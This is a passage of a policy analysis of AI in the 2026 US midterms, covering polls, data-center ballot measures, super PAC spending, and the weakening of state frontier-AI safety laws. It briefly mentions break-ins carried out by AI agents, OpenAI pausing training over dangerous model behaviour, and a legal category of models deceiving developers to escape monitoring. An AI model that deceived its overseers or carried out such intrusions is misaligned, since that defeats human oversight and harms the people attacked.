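### One percent and 56 percent

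After the midterms, commentators used two numbers to describe how much AI had mattered. The lower one comes from the Republican polling firm Cygnal. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said in a *Newsweek* webinar on November 10 that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

The high estimate, from NBC News' exit poll, is that for 56 percent of voters, AI and data centers were a major or even crucial consideration when they chose a candidate for Congress. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 23 percent called them crucial and 33 percent called them major. The combined figure appeared in headlines such as *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (EPIC, 2026), in which a privacy group shared another site's article.

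"Cite AI" describes that answer loosely, since voters did not have to bring up the subject themselves. It is also unclear whether the question covered AI in general. Lundry writes "AI and data centers", while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says the same poll's question was about "AI data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, and the two networks have long shared an exit poll. Many of the 56 percent were probably thinking of data centers and electricity bills.

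The table shows how the results vary with the question. OpenAI paid for the survey of 1,952 registered voters by TrueDot, a polling firm. The AP Voter Poll is the Associated Press' survey of midterm voters.

| Survey | What voters had to say | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, from Mills | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC News, October, from Reason | AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
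| TrueDot, October 29, from Lundry | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| AP Voter Poll, from Lundry | AI data centers were "crucial" | about 25% |
| TrueDot, half the sample | Data centers influenced their vote, and then how much | 33% |
| NBC News exit poll, from Lundry | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, other half | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced them "a lot" or "some" | 57% |

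The low figures come from questions that allow one answer, and the high ones from questions that let people rate each issue separately. In the NBC exit poll, 90 percent also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. Including the share for AI and data centers, the total is 382 percent, so the average voter gave that rating to nearly four of the five issues. A voter angry about prices and opposed to a nearby data center could call both major factors in the NBC poll, then tell Cygnal that prices drove her vote.

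TrueDot's experiment shows how much of the difference is due to wording. The firm split its sample at random and asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them. With the other half, it began by asking whether those positions had influenced them at all. The extra question cut the share reporting an influence from 57 to 33 percent. The random split makes this 24-point gap hard to dismiss, even though OpenAI may have welcomed a low number.

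Voters can be influenced by an issue and still vote for their usual party, so neither the 1 percent nor the 56 percent figure measures the share of votes that AI changed. CBS News reported, for example, that most Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

A small group can still decide a close race, since each voter who switches parties moves the margin by two votes. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted over data centers and beat him by about five points, so about 2.5 percent of voters would have had to switch over data centers for the issue to have decided the race. If 3 percent of Ohio voters put data centers first, as in the national polls, five in six of them would have had to be people who otherwise preferred Husted. That is unlikely, though some voters who ranked the issue lower could have switched too.

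### Data centers on the ballot

Opponents of data-center development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia, reported by Mills. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. Lundry, who built an election-night tracker, used a wider count of 47 measures in 10 states, and the restrictive side won 46 of them. The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota.

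These landslides are consistent with the 1 percent. A ballot measure asks about one subject, so a voter who cares far more about grocery prices can oppose a data center without giving up any of her other priorities. When she chooses a senator, her one vote has to cover every issue. The ballot results therefore measure what voters want much better than how much they care. Some residents did care a great deal. People in Wilmington, Ohio, collected enough signatures to force a vote on four rezonings, and about 80 percent of voters then chose to overturn each one.

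The results also come from unusual places. Only about 260,000 people voted on Lundry's 47 measures, and many lived in towns where a developer had already proposed a project or residents had organized against one. But national surveys also find opposition to data centers. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed one in their community.

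The size of the majorities varied with the type of measure.

| Type of measure in Lundry's count | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
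| Rule about procedure that does not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The Harwood measure was a procedural rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before approval of large industrial projects. About 75 percent of 430 voters rejected it. Without Harwood, the average for procedural rules was 57 percent. Five small contests are weak evidence, but they should worry supporters of licensing and mandatory testing, which are also procedural. Voters can picture a nearby data center more easily than an agency that reviews test results.

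### Did AI decide any races?

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. PBS News (2026), in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, noted that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers had ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, considered a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district the clearest case of the issue's influence.

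But a Democrat who attacked data centers and won might have won by as much without mentioning them, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. They gained at least seven Senate seats, including one in Kansas, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats. The AP Voter Poll found most voters exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)).

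In a Hart Research survey publicized by the advocacy group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). But voters can prefer a party's position on an issue and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

According to Reason, however, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, which kept Democrats from distinguishing themselves on the issue. Another possible explanation is that candidates in difficult states were more likely to run these ads. To separate the effect of the message from that of the candidate, researchers would need something closer to an experiment, such as showing the ads to a random half of a sample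 and then asking everyone how they planned to vote.

Politicians changed their behavior anyway. By early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent over $45 million since January on ads that mentioned data centers, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties rushing to distance themselves from projects that their own leaders had courted. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who won, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Politicians have to act before they know which issues will lose them votes, so an issue can influence them even if it turns out to change very few votes.

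### What the super PACs bought

AI companies and their investors also spent money to influence the elections. Most of it went to super PACs, political groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money directly to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tally by the writer Molly White cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

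There were two main networks, and each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans:

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that preempts state ones. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors.
- Public First, a different organization from the British research company of that name, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money was not used in elections.

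The networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the result is poor evidence either that voters rejected AI rules or that industry money works. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the two networks together had spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him.

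In the general election, Leading the Future mostly avoided competitive races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. People he interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. A group that spends in safe seats can also gain allies in Congress with little risk of backing a losing candidate, so its record of wins and losses would mean little.

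The largest exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a pediatrician who called her "Data Center Darline" and wanted a two-year moratorium on new data centers in the state. Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points. Other candidates backed by the industry did win. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) lists two in Florida, the Democratic congressman Jared Moskowitz and the new Republican governor, Byron Donalds.

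Graham's loss could mean that AI money hurts the candidates it is meant to help. In a Data for Progress poll that Friedman cites, about three-quarters of voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate known to be backed by an AI super PAC. But few voters learn who paid for an ad, and people who disapprove of a super PAC in a survey may still vote for its candidate. Party is a simpler explanation for the loss. In *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those backed by the pro-regulation network.

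Both networks' television and digital ads largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), so they were a poor test of opinion on it. Professional campaigners with tens of millions of dollars evidently thought other subjects would move more votes. Smaller groups such as Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, did run ads about candidates' positions on AI, but the effect of those ads in these elections is hard to separate from the national swing.

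### Popular but weak

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that AI safety polls well but gives politicians little reason to act. *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, which he wrote after Vance disowned the term "AI safety" in Paris in 2025, considers three ways a cause can gain political force and finds that AI safety has none of them.

A cause can advance because some voters put it first, but most voters rank AI safety far below other issues. Its opponents can appeal to things people already care about, such as economic growth, less bureaucracy and American power. A cause can also advance as part of a party's program when that party wins. Republicans attacked safety because it was associated with Democrats, he writes, but the association was too weak for Democrats to make it a priority. Finally, a cause can pass quietly with votes from both parties, usually only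 if it has few economic or political downsides. Strict rules on frontier models would have at least political downsides, because opponents could blame them for lost growth or for helping China.

Events in 2026 weakened the part of Leicht's argument about parties. Democrats attacked Trump's resistance to AI regulation during the campaign, and they won control of the Congress that takes office in January 2027. Abdul El-Sayed, their Senate candidate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and proposed a ban on superintelligence. But the issue-priority figures still support Leicht's main point. Even data centers were the top issue for only 3 percent, so safety tests for frontier models must have been the top issue for very few.

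An issue can worry a politician before voters care about it. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argues that legislators also consider what an opponent could make voters care about later. For example, a senator who votes to abolish safety tests may hear nothing from her constituents for two years. But if an AI system then shuts down a hospital in her state, her opponents will bring up that vote. Polls matter to her because they indicate which side the public would take once it paid attention.

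This makes a policy's popularity matter more than Leicht allows, but mostly in preventing deregulation. Voters can more easily blame a politician for voting to remove a protection than for failing to propose one. Before an accident, a senator who ignores a licensing bill is hard to single out for blame because the other 99 senators ignored it too.

### When the issue gets loud

Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, warns against trying to solve the problem of low salience by raising it, arguing that "high-salience AI politics is high-volatility AI policy." Politicians who take up a prominent issue connect it to whatever they already campaign on, such as corporate power or the cost of living. The policy then depends on how the public feels about those subjects, and its technical merits count for little.

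Leicht concedes that salience is very good at stopping policies. Attempts to block state AI laws failed against a coalition that ranged from Nashville musicians to people who fear human extinction. Its members only had to agree on what they opposed, and they agree much less about what to pass. Leicht therefore wants industry, experts and legislators to work quietly on precise measures, such as rules for frontier models or international treaties. On subjects that will become prominent anyway, such as jobs, he advises advocates to have good policies ready for politicians to adopt.

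The data-center votes support his prediction. AI became a prominent issue in 2026 largely because of electricity bills and land use, and the main result was local bans on data centers. A town's ban on data centers above 25 megawatts doesn't make a frontier model safer if the developer can train it in the next county.

Culpepper's research is the strongest reason to doubt Leicht's remedy, because it finds that business usually wins quiet negotiations. Leicht answers that the pro-regulation side, unlike the poor charities that fought big tobacco, has money and access of its own. Public First's spending in New York supports his point about money. But business also has an information advantage, which money only partly offsets. Only developers fully know what their unreleased models can do, and the British government's testing body has to rely on their cooperation to find out.

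Companies may also see no reason to compromise unless they fear something worse. Leicht accepts that this makes it rational for advocates to try to make AI matter more to voters, and he urges industry to bargain before they do. But his strategy requires a believable threat of public anger, and campaigners can't create one if they never appeal to the public. Private negotiations and public campaigns may therefore depend on each other more than his argument suggests.

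He also considers the objection that his approach excludes the public from a decision that affects everyone. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution first and let voters judge the results. That fairly describes representative government when voters can see the results. But if the negotiators agree on weak tests and nothing goes wrong for five years, voters will have little to judge until a serious accident.

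How much volatility to accept depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Leicht acknowledges that someone who thinks quiet politics will probably end in catastrophe has good reason to gamble on a poorly targeted public backlash. A clumsy law is a greater loss for people who expect moderate risks and competent regulators.

### From data centers to frontier models

People who dislike AI are more likely to support regulating it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey from February and March 2026 (*AI Topline*), 83 percent of people with a very negative view of AI thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43 percent of those with a very positive view. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician who wants to regulate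 frontier models can reasonably expect most people who are angry about data centers not to object.

Much of the anger is local. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about building data centers, they split 40 to 40 percent on building them nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Many of these opponents would be satisfied if the developer went elsewhere. Nobody can move the risks of a frontier model to another town, so a rule about those risks cannot draw active support from that kind of opposition.

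Surveys disagree about what bothers people most about data centers. Higher electricity bills came first in TrueDot's poll, at 23 percent, with harm from AI at 15 percent. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found in April that people's expectations about quality of life in their community affected support more than any other factor. A legislature could address the main complaints in both surveys, without regulating frontier models, by requiring data centers to pay for their own power and be built farther from houses.

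Still, the 15 percent who worry most about AI itself is a much larger share than the 1 percent who said AI drove their vote. Political strategists in both parties told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that voters connected data centers with general fears about AI and big technology companies, as well as with water and farmland. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard people complain that the world was "spinning faster" and out of their control. These voters may see data centers as a symbol of AI, and a candidate could try to redirect their anger toward the companies that build the models.

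Anger about jobs translates less easily into support for AI safety policy. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo that they feared for careers they had just begun, but a model can pass every safety test and still replace them. They may want retraining, limits on layoffs or higher taxes on companies. Slowing AI development would also help them by delaying job losses, so worry about jobs could add support for a slowdown but little for licensing or testing.

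Parents' worries lead to yet another kind of law. A state can require age checks for chatbots or ban those that pose as romantic partners for children, and developers can comply without changing how they train frontier models. Liability is one possible link to frontier safety, because a law that makes a company pay when its chatbot harms a child could also cover a cyberattack if legislators write it that way. But a parents' group that has won protection for children has no particular reason to keep fighting for broader coverage.

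Some people who dislike AI also doubt that it is powerful. Leicht observes that many mainstream critics regard it as a scam that wastes water and electricity, and they are unlikely to demand protection from superintelligence. They can vote against a data center alongside people who fear human extinction, but the two groups would probably disagree over a bill to license frontier models. In his earlier essay, Leicht advised safety advocates not to join environmentalists in fighting data centers, because opponents would later blame the advocates for the environmentalists' least popular demands.

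The data-center backlash shows how quickly an issue can grow. Reason calls data centers practically a non-issue as recently as 2025, and Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that opinion swung from cautiously optimistic to largely negative. Frontier models could provoke a similar backlash if an accident gave people something as visible as a building to object to. The break-ins by AI agents over the summer and early fall of 2026 had real victims, but AI stayed at the bottom of Cygnal's list.

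## Which AI safety duties survived in state law, and why?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require independent audits. Legislators in California and New York had voted for much more, including a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but their governors rejected it. Polls give little reason to think that voters wanted those cuts. Several federal attempts to block the state laws have also failed, probably more because of state officials than voters.

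### Two California bills

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and the electorate hardly changed in between, so the differences between the bills are a fair guide to what the governor would accept. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the text of the signed law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

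| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with a duty to take reasonable care against critical harm | Required and published, but the company sets its own standards |
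| Shutdown | Ability to shut the model down promptly, before training starts | No requirement |
| Release | Illegal if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Legal, with a published summary of the company's risk assessment |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, though the plan must describe the use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
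| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus some contractors and advisers | Mainly employees who work on safety risks |
| Legal exposure for harm | State attorney general can sue for damages, including punitive damages | No new claim for damages |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that was too dangerous, whatever their safety plans said. SB 53 instead requires them to publish a safety plan, follow it and not lie about it. A company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has probably complied, but breaking a safety promise that used to be voluntary now carries a legal penalty. According to the law's findings, the major developers were already publishing such plans, so for them SB 53 mostly made an existing practice compulsory.

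SB 1047's maximum penalties for an expensive model would have been much larger than SB 53's. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on computing to train a model, and a violation then causes injuries. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, in addition to damages. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. But SB 53 doesn't give developers immunity, so an injured person can still sue for negligence under ordinary law.

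The bills also define incidents differently. SB 1047 included theft of a model, failure of safety controls and a model acting on its own, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 as the California Legislature passed it, most events count only once somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. So a developer could have argued more easily under SB 53 than under SB 1047 that it did not have to report a break-in like those AI agents carried out in 2026.

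SB 53 was stronger in a few places. Large developers must regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

### Why Newsom signed the second bill

The legislature passed both bills, so the governor was the binding constraint. SB 1047 passed by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 for the milder bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber (27 senators and 54 Assembly members). SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly,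 and California legislators had not overridden any governor since around 1980.

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it didn't account for whether a company was using its model in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence. But he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that it might have to act without Congress.

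The complaint about size explains little by itself, because SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and also applies regardless of where a company uses its model. Newsom might answer that a badly drawn threshold does less damage when companies only have to publish documents. But in his message he did not specifically criticize audits, the shutdown requirement or the size of the penalties. He called for "severe consequences for bad actors", which is hard to reconcile with a $1 million limit.

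Newsom also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Several of the largest developers had lobbied against the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it because they thought it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support.

Prominent Democrats opposed the bill too. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it. Among AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, but the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would hurt universities and open-source developers.

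After the veto, Senator Wiener's office warned that companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public. Newsom asked Li and two other academic and policy leaders to head an expert group on frontier models. The group's report, published in June 2025, compared AI companies with tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about cancer. It recommended that developers disclose their risk assessments and report incidents, and it also discussed independent evaluation.

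The report helps explain why SB 53 relies on disclosure, but not why legislators kept weakening the bill after the report came out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from September, says legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited most incident reports to cases of actual harm. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The committee had earlier approved the bill 10 to 0, when its analysis still listed the audits.

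The September analysis lists only business groups as opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby, opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted changes. Anthropic supported it. The business groups may have weakened the bill directly, or legislators may have feared another veto from Newsom if the groups stayed unhappy.

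Voters' views could explain why Newsom wanted to sign some AI safety law, since he had promised one and polls showed that most Californians favored regulation. They don't explain the cuts, since most voters supported even SB 1047 when polls gave both sides' arguments. Low salience is a more likely explanation, because few Californians would choose a candidate based on whether a deadline was 72 hours or 15 days. Newsom also could not run for a third term, so he could disappoint supporters of strict rules with little political risk, while the companies cared about the details.

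Federal politics changed between the two bills, so comparing them is an imperfect test. Donald Trump became president, and Congress had still passed no AI safety law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom described the second bill as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". He might therefore have accepted slightly more regulation in 2025 than in 2024, but the second bill required much less.

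### New York's RAISE Act

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), passed in June 2025, was stricter than SB 53. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required incident reports within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill did not require audits, and legislators had already dropped the original version's section on employees' rights.

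Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She complained in her official memorandum of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

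The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, no longer bans dangerous deployments. Penalties fell by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul's complaint about vagueness applies to the deployment ban, because people can disagree about which risks are unreasonable. But vagueness can't explain the cut in penalties, because a $10 million penalty is as specific as a $1 million one.

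New York kept the 72-hour deadline but narrowed the set of incidents it applies to. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and charge large developers for its running costs. To develop or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement with that office and renew it every two years. The statement has to identify the company's owners and contacts, but the company doesn't have to prove that its model is safe, as it might under a licensing system.

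The New York legislature had passed the original bill by more than the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, but it accepted Hochul's terms, as New York legislators usually do when a governor asks for amendments. The governor again limited what became law, partly because legislators chose not to use their override power. An override would have appealed to them more if voters had been following the dispute.

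### Stricter laws in 2026

Governors had a similar effect elsewhere. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes state legislators returning with narrower bills after governors stopped broad ones that the governors considered too hard on the industry. Many of the new bills deal with chatbots for children or with employers' use of AI.

Illinois's SB 315 may be the strictest frontier AI law in the country, according to Duball and White's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (2026). It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits begin in 2028.

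Illinois's audit requirement restores a duty that California legislators had removed less than a year earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists it as the most notable addition to a law that otherwise closely follows California's definitions and structure. Audits make it harder for a company to publish a good plan and then ignore it. But the company still writes the plan, so an auditor may have little to say about weak requirements.

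There is no evidence that people in Illinois want audits more than Californians do. Pritzker had a smaller AI industry to protect than Newsom, and companies had already begun to prepare the documents that an auditor would check. The wait until 2028 probably helped too. These explanations are guesses, but each concerns the burden a strict rule places on politicians and companies, and none requires a change in public opinion.

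California then began to prepare for AI audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that on September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills that set criteria for independent AI verifiers and create a state registry of auditors by 2029. Only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the laws cover. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed.

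These laws regulate auditors, but SB 53 does not require developers to hire one. The laws could make it easier for California to add that requirement later. The original SB 53 would have delayed the requirement until 2030, and one argument for the delay was that there were too few AI auditors.

Some people think the states were right to begin with disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A required test might be out of date within a year. That is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute, but a weaker one against SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. Courts judge reasonable care by what a careful developer would do at the time, so the standard can change with the technology.

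A large developer will now face similar rules in three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls this "a de facto national framework". Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly argues that how California applies SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

### The Senate removes a moratorium

Republicans in Congress had tried to stop such laws before New York or Illinois passed theirs. In May 2025 the House approved a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, so that it could stay in the budget bill and pass with a simple majority. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

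The moratorium had more support among senators than that vote suggests. Two days earlier, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn then decided the exemptions were too weak and withdrew her support. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters had little reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Republican leaders had few votes to spare on the budget bill itself, which passed that day only because Vice President Vance broke a 50–50 tie.

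State officials had campaigned hard against the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May, and about 260 state legislators from all 50 states wrote in June. Four days before the vote, 17 Republican governors asked their party's leaders to drop it. These letters mattered more than ordinary lobbying because the governors and senators had the same supporters.

### Trump's order and what followed

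Republican leaders tried again late in 2025 but could not get preemption into the annual defense bill. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money.

Only Congress, a court or the state itself can undo a state law, so the executive order worked mainly as a threat. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, according to National Law Review, and Illinois and California passed their laws in 2026. All three states had Democratic governors, who had little to fear from defying Trump and might gain from it.

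The threat seems to have worked better on Republican legislators, making them reluctant to pass AI bills. In February 2026 the White House told legislators in Utah that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans, and the bill did not become law. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had argued that an executive order could not override state legislation. A bill there on parental consent and the sale of personal data passed the Senate 35 to 2 but died in the House, according to AI Law Wiki.

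The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws was unresolved at the end of November. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June that would preempt state laws for three years. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, from October, describes a court fight over Colorado's AI law, which mainly addresses discrimination, not catastrophic risks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29 that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since the previous December.

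### Voters or state officials?

The moratorium's failure partly fits the idea that public opinion sets a floor for regulation. A majority of likely voters opposed the moratorium, although House leaders and much of the industry supported it.

The reasons wavering Republicans gave had more to do with state powers and particular groups. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, said she hadn't known it included the moratorium and would have voted no because the moratorium violated states' rights. Blackburn talked about children and about musicians, who are both popular and an organized industry in Tennessee. She announced a campaign for governor the next month, so she had reason to care about both Tennesseans' opinions and their governor's powers.

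State politicians do not object to preemption in general. SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and the Illinois law reserves AI regulation for the state. A legislator who stops Chicago from regulating AI but objects when Congress wants to stop Illinois is probably defending her own authority. She may also believe that one set of state rules is better than dozens of local ones, but members of Congress make the same argument about the states.

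The public's influence is clearest in child-safety laws. Cruz offered to exempt them to win Blackburn's vote, and Trump's order told his advisers not to preempt them in the bill they were to draft for Congress. Both men seem to have expected trouble from voters if they attacked those laws. Neither offered a similar exemption for laws on frontier models, which suggests that voters would accept much weaker protections there, or that politicians believe they would.

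Public opinion still helped the state officials, because governors could oppose the moratorium without worrying that their voters wanted it, and senators who supported it could not claim public support. But the governors had a strong reason to fight it even if voters had been indifferent. On this evidence, resistance from state officials and a few Republican senators was enough to stop the moratorium, and it is unclear whether public opposition would have been enough without them.

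A federal law with strong safety rules would better distinguish the two explanations. Many voters might accept preemption in exchange for those rules, but governors and state legislators would still lose their powers. If most voters supported the law and state officials fought it as hard as they fought the moratorium, the officials would be defending their powers rather than the public's wishes.

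## Which safety measures have AI companies adopted, and under what pressure?

AI companies have published safety plans, let outsiders inspect some of their work and occasionally delayed training, but they have not stopped building more capable models. OpenAI paused parts of its training twice in 2026 because its models behaved dangerously, and new laws led it to publish some of its rules. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. There is only circumstantial evidence that public opinion influenced either company.

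Some safety measures cost a company far more than others, and a few are not in its power to take alone.

| Measure | Main cost to the company | Can it act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Staff time, and embarrassment if it breaks its own rules | Yes |
| Allow outside testing | Risk of leaked secrets or unwelcome findings | Yes |
| Delay a release | Lost sales while rivals catch up | Yes |
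| Stop training | Idle computers and a later successor model | Yes, but a long stop could cost it its place among the leaders |
| Accept liability | Damages and insurance | Partly, since it can promise customers compensation, but courts and legislatures decide what it owes everyone else |
| Accept a license | Delay, and the chance of refusal | No, because a government has to set up the licensing system |

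### Slowing down only if rivals do

Suppose two equally advanced companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first company.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

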